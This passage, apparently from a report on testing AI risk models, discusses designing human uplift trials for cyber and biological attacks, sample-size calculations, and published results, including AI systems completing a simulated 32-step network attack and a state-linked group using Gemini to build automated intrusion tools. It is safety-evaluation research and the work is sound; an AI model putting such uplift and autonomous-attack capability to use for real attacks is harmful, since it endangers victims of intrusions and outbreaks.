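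A trial can also cover several steps. In a segmented design, a participant who fails one step gets a working starting point for the next, so everyone attempts every step. The researcher learns where people get stuck and loses less data to early failures. But the measured success rates include participants who failed the previous step, whereas the model's probabilities apply only to attackers who passed it. Suppose half the participants can do both steps of a two-step sequence and the other half can do neither. Each step has a 50% success rate, and multiplying the two gives 25%, although half the participants could complete the sequence. The team should therefore also record who passes every step without being given a new starting point.

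### What each arm can use

To match SaferAI's baseline, the control arm must have no useful AI. Ordinary internet access no longer guarantees this, because search engines now show AI-written answers and more web pages contain AI-generated text. McCaslin and colleagues suggest keeping the control arm off certain search engines or websites.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone worked on the study's laptops. For the control arm, the team blocked chatbots, email and messaging apps on both the laptops and the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them.

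If attackers can already download a capable model, a government deciding whether to worry about a new system may need to know what the new system adds to that model. Researchers could measure this by adding a third arm with the best downloadable model, which would require 50% more participants. They would still use the comparison with no AI to score SaferAI's forecast.

The AI system also has to match the forecast. For SaferAI's estimates, the team should run the benchmark on the exact configuration that participants will use, including any extra tools, with safeguards turned off. Hong and colleagues chose models from three companies based on the models' scores on biology benchmarks, and used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A trial with safeguards on is also worth running, but it measures what the public can get from the product, and a small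 effect could result from either a weak model or a strong filter.

Practical rules for choosing models can pull a study away from the strongest systems. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), a published plan for a trial on repairing software flaws, includes only models that participants can use free of charge and without an account. This is sensible for studying how ordinary developers get on with everyday assistants, but a forecast for frontier AI would need another trial.

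Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Training reduces these differences, but if only the AI arm gets it, the course may teach that arm something about the task itself. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms. Hong and colleagues did this by giving participants a four-hour course before assigning them to arms. The researcher can also measure AI experience at recruitment and balance it between the arms. A modeller who assumes that attackers have practised with the system for six months should not expect the same effect in a study whose participants had an afternoon's instruction.

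### Time, pay and the primary outcome

The time limit partly determines which risk factor the trial measures. Suppose AI halves the time a task takes but does not help anyone who would otherwise have failed. Both arms will succeed equally often if the limit is generous, but if it is tight, many control participants will run out of time and the AI could appear to double the chance of success. In SaferAI's model, faster work belongs under attempts per actor, and only the ability to finish at all belongs under probability of success. The team should therefore record completion times as well as successes, and set the limit to match how long a real attacker would persist.

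Biolo and colleagues raised their time limit from 20 minutes per task to 30 for the main study after a pilot with eight doctoral students. In the pilot, the median time without AI was 18 minutes, and participants said they often needed longer.

Pay affects how long participants persist. Real attackers may work for weeks towards a large reward, while a volunteer on a flat fee can give up within hours. McCaslin and colleagues recommend an hourly rate suited to participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out, so a trial that offers them needs closer monitoring.

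The registration should name one primary outcome, scored by a machine if possible. In the example, the test program could write a secret code to a file to prove that it ran. Biolo and colleagues use hidden tests to catch repairs that pass the visible checks but leave the flaw in place. If only people can judge the work, they should not know which arm it came from. Gupta and colleagues hid this from the experts who scored their attack plans. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations remain part of any measured effect.

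### How many participants

For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the expected success rate in the control arm and p₂ the rate in the AI arm. The 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842. The first number sets a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level, two-sided). The second sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power).

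For a rise from 20% to 40%, the bracketed term is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 and the squared difference is 0.04. The formula gives 78.5, so the trial needs 79 people per arm to detect the rise. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the bracketed term barely changes, to 0.37, but the squared difference falls to 0.01, so the trial needs 291 people per arm, roughly four times as many for half the effect.

| Comparison | Control | With AI | People per arm |
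|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling from 20% | 20% | 40% | 79 |
| Ten-point rise from 20% | 20% | 30% | 291 |
| Running code (SaferAI, October 2025 AI) | 50% | 61% | 317 |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 11% | 586 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 856 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 1,013 |

The last four rows use SaferAI's most likely values, and most existing trials are far too small to detect effects of that size. Half of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had about 110 participants or fewer. A trial with 110 people split into two arms is large enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 44%. Testing SaferAI's forecasts for single steps therefore requires large trials or designs that get more information from each participant.

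A stricter significance level raises the required sample sizes further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's impact, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At that level, the sample sizes in the first two rows rise to 134 and 493.

Dropout also increases the number of participants a study needs. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. This is the right approach because excluding them could unbalance the arms, but it shrinks the measured effect. With the same dropout rate, true completion rates of 20% and 40% would be measured as about 17% and 33%, and a trial would need 102 people per arm instead of 79.

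A crossover design, where each person does some tasks with AI and some without, can require fewer participants because it compares people with themselves. Biolo and colleagues calculate that 60 participants are enough to detect a "medium" effect. The smaller sample depends on an analysis that accounts for the pairing of each person's results. But for one of their main outcomes, they plan a test that treats every submission as independent, even though each person makes two under each condition.

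The order of the conditions can also confound the results. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one group planned without AI on the first day and revised with AI on the second, while the control-only group stayed home on the second day. An improvement between the days could come from the AI or from another day's work. A group that revised without AI would have separated the two effects. Biolo and colleagues avoid this problem by having half the participants do a given task with AI while the other half do it without.

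### What a null result leaves open

Suppose a trial has 20 people in each arm, and 4 succeed without AI and 6 with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −17 to +37. The result is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with AI lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it. A trial of this size would miss a true rise from 20% to 40% about seven times in ten.

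The reader should therefore check whether the interval excludes the forecast. Even 79 people per arm would be too few for the running-code example. If SaferAI's 50% and 61% were correct, nine in ten trials of that size would find a difference between about −2 and +24 points, so a result of zero would not be surprising. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few people in either arm completed the sequence, and the interval for the ratio between the arms ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a tenfold uplift on that task but not a doubling.

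A team trying to show that an AI system gives no meaningful help should register in advance the largest effect it would consider harmless. It can then make the claim only if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies below that figure.

Significant results from small trials are also unreliable. With 20 participants in each arm and 4 successes among the controls, the AI arm would need at least 10 successes for significance, a rise of 30 percentage points. If the true rise is 20 points, every significant result exaggerates it by at least 50%.

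Romero-Severson and colleagues argue instead that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should aim for detailed records of what participants do. Their own observations partly support this. In early sessions, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have, a problem that a success rate would not have revealed. But detailed records of ten people cannot distinguish an 11-point effect from a 30-point one, so researchers can use them to correct a risk model's structure but not to test its numbers.

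### How trials go wrong

Control participants who use AI make the arms more alike. If a fifth of the control arm gets the full benefit, a true rise from 20% to 40% appears as a rise from 24% to 40%, and the trial needs 130 people per arm instead of 79. Signs that control participants are using AI include blocked connection attempts in the network logs and sudden improvements after a night at home.

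Paskov and colleagues report a useful remedy for rule-breaking, an "amnesty" at the end of the study when participants can admit to it without losing pay. In the exit survey run by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI. The team repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions. The main analysis should still keep everyone in the arm they were assigned to, because people who cheat may differ from those who don't.

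Sharing between participants has a similar effect, since one person with AI can pass its advice to a friend without it. The best clue is identical mistakes. In a cyber trial, two people who make the same odd typing error in their commands have probably talked. Each participant also needs a separate copy of the server, because someone who crashes a shared one, or leaves it unlocked, changes the task for the next person. If the arms can't be kept apart, the researcher can assign whole classes or offices to one arm, but this again takes more people. With groups of ten whose members' results are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the required sample rises from 79 to 115 per arm.

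A task can also be too easy or too hard to show a difference. The task in the Los Alamos pilot was too easy, because most control volunteers finished it when they had two attempts and some expert help. The task in the trial by Hong and colleagues was too hard, with completion rates of 5% to 7%. Both teams learned more from intermediate steps than from the final result. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an easy task harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. Each change adds an assumption about what attackers face, so a modeller would need to know about it before making a forecast. Researchers also need to record any help that staff give and separately score what the participant had done unaided.

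If the registration is public, readers can easily spot outcomes that changed after registration by comparing it with the published report. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains on nearly every set of computer-based biology questions, but none on a long-form virology test. A team free to choose its primary outcome after seeing such results could have reported either a large gain or none. New analyses are legitimate if the report labels them, as when Hong and colleagues marked their pooled estimate as post hoc. They had registered their analysis plan before learning which results came from which arm. This prevents a team from choosing a method based on the result it gives, but registering the plan before the first session would also rule out changes prompted by watching the trial.

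AI systems may change during a study and are often out of date by the time the study is published. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model the researcher was using began refusing more requests, although its name stayed the same. If such a change reaches only some participants, those given AI access no longer all receive the same treatment. Using a fixed version of the model prevents this, if the AI company agrees to keep that version available.

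An uplift study can be out of date by the time it is published. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when readers wanted to know about newer models. Rerunning a trial with human participants costs more than rerunning a benchmark. But a late result still tests the risk model. SaferAI's forecasts link an effect to a benchmark score, so a trial of an older system with a known score checks that link just as well.

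### Reporting the study and withholding the dangerous parts

STREAM's 28 formal criteria apply to benchmark tests, but McCaslin and colleagues add preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run such studies. They ask researchers to report how they chose the task and whether experts helped, what they meant by terms such as "novice", how they recruited participants, and what the sample was too small to show. They also ask for the participants' AI experience and training, the models and tools they used, whether safeguards were on, and what the team did about cheating. They refer researchers to two medical checklists, SPIRIT for the trial's protocol and CONSORT for its results.

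*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a quick way to check a study's conclusion, which should specify the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. For the running-code example, a sound conclusion might be that, among 634 penetration testers, access to a named system raised the share who ran the test program within four hours by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 19), compared with search without AI answers. The claim "AI makes hackers more dangerous" leaves out most of these details.

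Safety concerns limit both what participants can be asked to do and what the report can disclose. An ethics board should review the plan before anyone takes part. In a cyber trial, participants can browse the web on one machine and attack targets on a second machine with no outside connection. Biology trials use harmless substitutes for dangerous agents, which makes the trials safer but less representative of the real threat.

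A full account of a realistic attack task, including the most helpful AI responses, could serve as an attack manual. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement on what it saw. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with several levels of access. The public registration can omit the same details and include a cryptographic hash of the full protocol, a short code computed from the file that would change if the file were later edited. Keeping the task private also preserves it for later trials, since an AI system trained on a published solution would gain an advantage unrelated to its general ability.

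## What uplift studies have found and how far the results carry

Published uplift studies report anything from no detectable effect to a fourfold improvement, even when they test AI systems of the same generation. Most of these studies are about biology. Before using a figure from one in a model of ransomware, a modeller needs to know why the results differ so much and whether the trial participants resemble criminals enough for the figure to apply.

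### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues was the largest in a physical laboratory when it appeared in February 2026. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025 they worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions, with equipment and materials but no written procedures. They had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing virus particles and measuring RNA. The AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

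The primary outcome was finishing all three middle tasks, which form the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people finished. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control arm's actual completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

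The cell culture task gave more information because more people completed it, 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. The ratio of these rates is 1.25, with a range of about 0.97 to 1.6 by a standard calculation. People with AI also finished the task about six days sooner. When the team excluded participants who had missed too many sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, and the wider gap became statistically significant. That comparison is less trustworthy because excluding people can make the two groups less alike.

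After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as the primary outcome's by coincidence. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, and they conclude that the average uplift is probably modest.

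This average covers tasks with very different room for improvement. More than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could have raised that success rate by a factor of at most 1.8. Fewer than 7% succeeded at the core sequence, so a perfect assistant could have raised that rate fifteenfold. A modeller therefore needs to check how often attackers already succeed at a step of an attack before applying 1.42 to it.

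The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of them, which suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, although it did not help more of them finish the core sequence. The AI's advice was useful for routine procedures such as cell culture but often wrong for DNA assembly, where models produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but these were correct about as often as the control arm's.

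Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because people who are stuck may ask the AI more questions.

The Los Alamos pilot suggests a larger effect, but it had only ten participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that three of the five volunteers with ChatGPT o1 completed the bacterial experiment at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The success rate was three times as high with ChatGPT o1, but a standard calculation gives an interval for that ratio of about 0.5 to 20. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time. The results after a second attempt are less clear, because the paper reports a total of three successes in the control group but describes only one more after the first attempt,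 which would make two.

### Larger effects on questions and plans

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports much larger effects for work done on a computer. The 57 participants were biology novices who answered difficult questions or wrote code, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, it raised average scores from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts achieved without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is biased in the novices' favor if they had more time.

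The study reports the overall effect as 4.16 times greater accuracy, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but labels the interval as one for an odds ratio. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too, since the accuracy figures, 17% and 5%, differ by a factor of only about 3.4. The evidence also comes from fewer people than the total of 57 suggests, because only ten participants answered the questions in six of the eight test sets, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did coding and other long tasks, typically one each.

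AI companies have also run smaller trials. Gupta and colleagues list an Anthropic trial on biological misuse that reported uplifts of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people per condition. They list only descriptive statistics for it, without confidence intervals. Ratios from such small groups can be very uncertain. For example, if two of ten people succeeded without AI and five of ten with it, the ratio would be 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 10. A graded score would give a narrower interval than a yes-or-no outcome, but the difference between 2.53 and 1.70 could still easily be due to chance.

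The same list includes three studies from 2024 that found no statistically significant uplift in biological or mixed tasks. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan attacks with or without AI, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with GPT-4, and Anthropic tested 30 experts with Claude 3. The larger ratios for the 2025 models may reflect better AI, but the trials also differed in their participants and tasks, so the results don't establish a trend.

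| Study | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 153 people | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Same trial, post hoc | Typical laboratory task | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 10 people | Bacterial experiment, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Ratio 3 (about 0.5–20) |
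| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Anthropic, 8–10 people per condition | Biological misuse, Claude Opus 4 | – | – | Ratio 2.53 (none listed) |

Gupta and colleagues' own trial was much larger. Its 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which experts then graded blind. The team declared "material uplift" only if AI improved both new and existing plans significantly and by at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The standard is demanding, so AI could have helped without meeting it. In the chemical plans, for example, AI improved some operational elements when participants revised their work. After the developer added safeguards for radiological misuse, the model no longer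 met the standard.

Nobody carried out these plans, so the grades are expert judgements. They are useful for comparing the arms, because the same pool of experts graded all the plans in a domain, but they are a poor guide to real success rates. For biological plans written with AI, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. A risk modeller who treated these grades as ground truth would be checking one set of expert estimates against another.

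### Why the figures differ

Differences between AI models explain little of the gap between the laboratory trial and the computer-based study, since both used leading models from mid-2025. Safeguards don't seem to explain it either. Hong and colleagues found the smaller effect in the laboratory trial even though they used models without safety classifiers, and nine in ten participants with AI in the computer-based study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

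Part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.25 arises because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a ratio of success rates. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a success rate of 5% to about 18%, more than tripling it, but would raise the control arm's 55.3% success rate in cell culture to about 84%, only 1.5 times as high. Expressed as an odds ratio, the observed effect on cell culture is about 1.8, which is closer to 4.16 but still well below it.

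The more important reason is probably how much of the task the AI could do itself. The best AI system working alone scored higher than novices using AI on most of the computer-based tests that had data for both. On a molecular biology test, for instance, it scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. A novice could therefore gain a lot just by copying the AI's answer. In a laboratory, a novice with a correct answer must still handle the cells, keep them free of contamination and notice when something looks wrong.

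Assisted novices clearly beat the best AI system on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, and that result may not reflect a real advantage. A few participants found the exam's questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

Measured uplift also depends on what resources the control arm has. In the long-form virology task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method, and the two arms scored about the same, 53% with AI and 58% without. AI may have helped mainly by finding and explaining information, which was less useful once everyone had the key source. However, the task also had an incomplete prompt, and the models refused some requests.

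Finally, some participants in the computer-based study had experience testing or prompting language models. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general training, and 40% of their AI arm never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of cells or equipment. More practised users might have gained more, so the trial is better evidence of how much the models helped novices in 2025 than of the most help they could give.

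In cyber attacks, as in the computer-based study, a person can run an AI system's output directly as code or commands. This is a reason to expect more uplift than in a laboratory. But attackers don't work on a fixed question, because defenders can detect them and respond.

### People using AI on cyber tasks

The closest studies of people on cyber tasks do not settle the size of this uplift. Biolo and colleagues have so far reported only their pilot on repairing software flaws, in which eight doctoral students made 16 submissions with GPT-4o mini and 16 without AI. The average time was 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without. Half the submissions with AI passed all the security tests, compared with 44% of those without. Participants produced two "fake fixes" without AI and none with it. These fixes passed the visible functional tests but left a security flaw. The team had expected AI to cause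 more fake fixes, but the pilot is far too small to contradict that hypothesis.

The pilot tested a small, free model on defensive work, which involved finding the cause of a known flaw and repairing it. Some of the skills this takes, such as understanding unfamiliar code, also help an attacker, but breaking into a company is a different task. Even the full study with 60 freelance developers will not give a success rate for SaferAI's ransomware group.

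Two studies of hacking competitions are closer to offensive work. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines whether a novice with an AI system that operates hacking tools can approach the results of people who attempted a national cybersecurity challenge. This comparison can show what a novice achieves with AI, but isolating uplift would require knowing how similar novices do without it.

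*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) uses data from a real competition to study how performance varies with how much work people leave to AI. If teams choose how much to delegate, differences in their performance may reflect skill as well as AI use. A strong team might delegate more because it knows how to check the results, or less because it doesn't need help. To estimate uplift, the organisers would have to assign the level of AI access at random.

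None of these three designs tests a forecast such as SaferAI's rise from 50% to 61% for running code, but modellers can use the studies to improve their assumptions about how people work with AI.

### Forecasts compared with the laboratory result

Forecasters predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial before they knew it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey after the trial team contacted it in August 2025, and asked respondents what share of each trial arm would finish the three core tasks.

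| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

The percentages are medians, and the ratios and differences are calculated from them. Most forecasters overestimated the success rates in both arms. Superforecasters came closest on these rates and virologists did worst. However, the virologists' ratio of 1.3 between the arms was the closest to the result, and it almost equals the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks with their combined model. The virologists' knowledge of laboratory work may have made them too optimistic about novices in general without making them especially optimistic about AI. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences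 between the groups were not statistically significant.

The median forecast was clearly wrong about how many people with AI would succeed, but the trial was too small to show that it was wrong about the relative effect of AI. The 95% interval for the AI arm's completion rate runs from about 1% to 13%, which excludes the forecast of 27%. The interval for the uplift ratio runs up to 2.62, which includes the forecast of 2.3. A risk model that multiplies a baseline by an uplift depends on both the completion rate and the ratio.

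People, not a risk model, made these predictions. The biology trials described above did not test a forecast calculated from a risk model, and Murray and colleagues' December 2025 report described registering such forecasts as a plan. The survey is still relevant to SaferAI's method, which also gets its numbers from experts. If cyber experts overestimate what people will achieve with AI too, the model's uplift estimates will be too high. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate effects.

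The opposite error is common in forecasts of AI capability. Parry and colleagues observe that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. People may therefore underestimate how quickly AI will improve while overestimating how much a novice will achieve with a given system. Each question put to SaferAI's experts specifies a level of capability, so they don't have to predict the pace of progress, and only overestimating what a novice will achieve would directly affect their answers.

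After learning the trial's result, the forecasters also predicted the outcome of repeats. Their median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. A repeat with newer models would test whether they have overcorrected.

### From participants to attackers

Even if a trial of a single cyber step produced a precise ratio for novices, that ratio could not simply replace the uplift in SaferAI's small-business model. The model's attackers already get into a network 60% of the time, so their success rate at this step cannot rise by a factor of more than 1.67. If AI multiplied their odds of success by 4.16, as it did for novices answering biology questions, the rate would rise to 86%, a factor of 1.44. This calculation assumes that AI changes the odds by the same factor for novices and professionals.

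The factor could be larger or smaller for experienced attackers. They can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, which Hong and colleagues suggest may explain why trained researchers have gained more from AI than the novices in their study did. But professional gangs have less to learn, and they can buy tools or hire specialists. The trial by Gupta and colleagues cannot show which effect is larger, because it excluded skilled people. The team reasoned that such people could already plan an attack without AI, and that mistaking their expertise for uplift would inflate the measured effect. A trial with penetration testers would do more to answer this question than further trials with students.

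Real attackers may also have more time. Participants in the study of attack plans had six hours on the first day, and the researchers told the graders to bear in mind that a real attacker might spend weeks or months. More time could increase the effect of AI, if attackers learn to use it well, or reduce the effect, if people without AI eventually find the same information.

Practice targets also differ from company networks. In a hacking competition, participants know that a solution exists, and usually nobody is trying to stop them. A real attacker has to find out whether a usable flaw exists while avoiding detection. Suppose AI raises the chance of running code on a test server from 50% to 61%, but its rapid, clumsy attempts also alert defenders, who stop a fifth of the intrusions that would otherwise have worked. The attacker's chance of success is then about 49%, slightly lower than without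 AI. Trials could measure this effect by adding a monitoring team that does not know which intruders are using AI.

It is also difficult to extrapolate from one task to a whole attack. In SaferAI's formula, a 22% improvement in one step raises the success rate of the whole attack by 22% if the other steps stay the same. This estimate will be too high if AI mainly helps weaker attackers, who then fail at later steps. Suppose 50 of 100 attackers pass the first step without AI, and 40 of those 50 pass the second. With AI, 61 pass the first step, but only 3 of the additional 11 pass the second. The number who pass both rises from 40 to 43, an increase of under 8%.

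In the laboratory trial, similarly, participants with AI were ahead at nearly every intermediate step, but they were no more likely than the control group to finish the core sequence. So few participants finished that chance could explain the lack of a difference. Still, a modeller who had measured only the intermediate steps would have predicted a larger effect on completion than the trial found.

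Even the complete laboratory sequence leaves out much of a biological attack. Someone trying to cause an outbreak would have to, among other things, obtain the kind of laboratory and materials that Hong and colleagues supplied, do in full the work they simplified, and combine the tasks into one project, which they did not ask anyone to do.

The forecasters also expected only part of any laboratory uplift to translate into harm. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, roughly doubling for a fivefold uplift. They may still have expected a strong effect on novices, because the estimate also includes accidents and attacks by experts. If novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk, making them five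 times as dangerous would double the total. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they show why a modeller has to specify which part of the risk an uplift applies to.

### Who attacks, how often, and at the highest level

A trial cannot measure how many people would choose to attack, because the researchers recruit the participants, pay them and assign their tasks. If AI raised the share of novices who can break into a test server from 5% to 20%, the group would contain four times as many capable people. Whether any of them would commit crimes depends on what they could earn, how likely they thought arrest was, what other work they had and whether they were willing to harm others. Researchers could ask about these things in a survey, but people may not answer honestly or know how they would act.

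Uplift trials also can't establish how many attempts each actor will make. A trial can show that AI cuts a two-hour task to one hour, but an attacker may use the time saved to make more attempts, prepare each one better or stop work early. Evidence about actors and attempts has to come from observing real attackers.

A realistic trial isn't possible for OC5 espionage, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Few teams have skills, secret tools and support like those of the attackers in this scenario. Even if a government lent some of these teams to researchers, a two-arm trial would have too few to detect anything but an enormous effect. A realistic trial would also require a target defended like a weapons manufacturer or government ministry, months-long operations, and methods that the participating state would not want to reveal. Attacking a real target like this would be illegal and could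 cause an international crisis.

Researchers could instead have former government hackers attempt parts of the scenario, such as moving through a replica network undetected. Each test would measure one skill, and the participants may no longer have the tools they once used. The results could show that the model's estimate for one step is implausible, but they could not validate its estimate of yearly losses from espionage.

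### Testing AI on its own

Tests of AI working without a person avoid some of these limits because they need no volunteers, they can cover a whole attack, and researchers can repeat them whenever a new model appears. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a simulated 32-step network attack. One model completed it in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May.

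Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6. If the versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The results show that both versions could complete the attack, but they are weak evidence that the newer one was better.

A modest improvement at each step can also greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, completing 30% of runs would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and completing 60% would require 98.4%. A model could double its overall success rate by cutting its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, but the calculation shows why a test of one step may give little warning of a rapid rise in completed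 attacks.

A result like AISI's measures an AI system, so it belongs among a risk model's key risk indicators. It can be a better input than a set of puzzles because it tests whether a system can plan and carry out many steps in order. It isn't ground truth for the risk model's output, which is about human attackers and real victims. SaferAI's estimates imply a success rate of about 14% for the whole small-business attack with AI at saturation. A 60% success rate on a simulated network would not refute this figure, because the network, the steps and the defences are different.

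Such a test can still check the reasons behind the estimates. In the scenario of attacks on large infrastructure, SaferAI's simulated experts consistently argued that the AI of October 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. If that AI, running alone, had completed such an exploit on a realistic replica, their argument would have been wrong, regardless of exactly how much the AI would help an attacker.

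In the computer-based biology study, novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone, so an AI system's own success rate is not a reliable minimum for a person using it. An attacker who starts an autonomous system and leaves it to work might match its test results, but one who keeps interrupting it or rejects good suggestions might do worse. Skilled attackers could do much better than the system alone by stepping in when it gets stuck.

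Autonomous success would also affect a part of SaferAI's model that most trials don't test. If a system can carry out an attack with little supervision, staff time limits attempts less, and a group of ten might run many attacks at once. The test shows that such an attack is technically possible at a certain level of reliability, but not whether groups will attempt it, what it will cost them or how quickly defenders will notice.

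A stronger design would have skilled people attack the same simulated network with and without AI, and also run the AI system alone, while a defending team tried to detect every attack. Comparing people with and without AI would measure uplift, and the AI-only runs would show how much of the work the system could take over. Recording staff hours as well as successes would help modellers estimate how many attacks a group could attempt, though they would still need data on real groups to learn how many attacks those groups actually attempt.

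## Choosing and reading threat-intelligence metrics

Several kinds of organisation record real attacks to protect customers, solve crimes or price insurance, and each sees a different part of an attack. Before comparing a published figure with a model, a modeller needs to know which computers, customers or cases the figure covers, and what besides the attacks could change it.

### Who sees what

AI developers can see an attack before it begins because they hold the requests people send to their models. In September 2026 Google reported that a China-linked espionage group had used Gemini, Google's model, to design an automated system for breaking into networks. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the group did not get past trying to build the system, and Google disabled the assets behind it. But developers cannot see requests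 sent to a rival's model or to a model running on the attacker's own computer. Another China-linked group in Google's report used a tool for switching between Claude, Gemini and Codex, so any one developer may have seen only part of its work.

Email and cloud providers record attempted attacks on a very large scale, including the phishing messages and password guesses they block. They have more trouble detecting an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the login looks normal. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, an American security vendor, attributes 35% of cloud incidents in 2025 to the abuse of valid accounts.

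Vendors such as CrowdStrike install monitoring software on their customers' machines, and attackers have learned to work around it. In one intrusion in mid-2025, a group that CrowdStrike calls Scattered Spider copied a company's database of user accounts within three hours of getting in, touching only one monitored machine.

Incident responders, such as Google's subsidiary Mandiant, can often reconstruct each step of a breach, but only for victims who hire them. Police learn of crimes when victims report them. Insurers' data comes from claims, so it leaves out uninsured firms and losses too small to claim. Payment-tracing firms such as Chainalysis follow cryptocurrency into accounts they have linked to criminals. They can detect payments that victims kept secret, but they miss payments to accounts they have not yet identified, and tracing payments does not show recovery costs.

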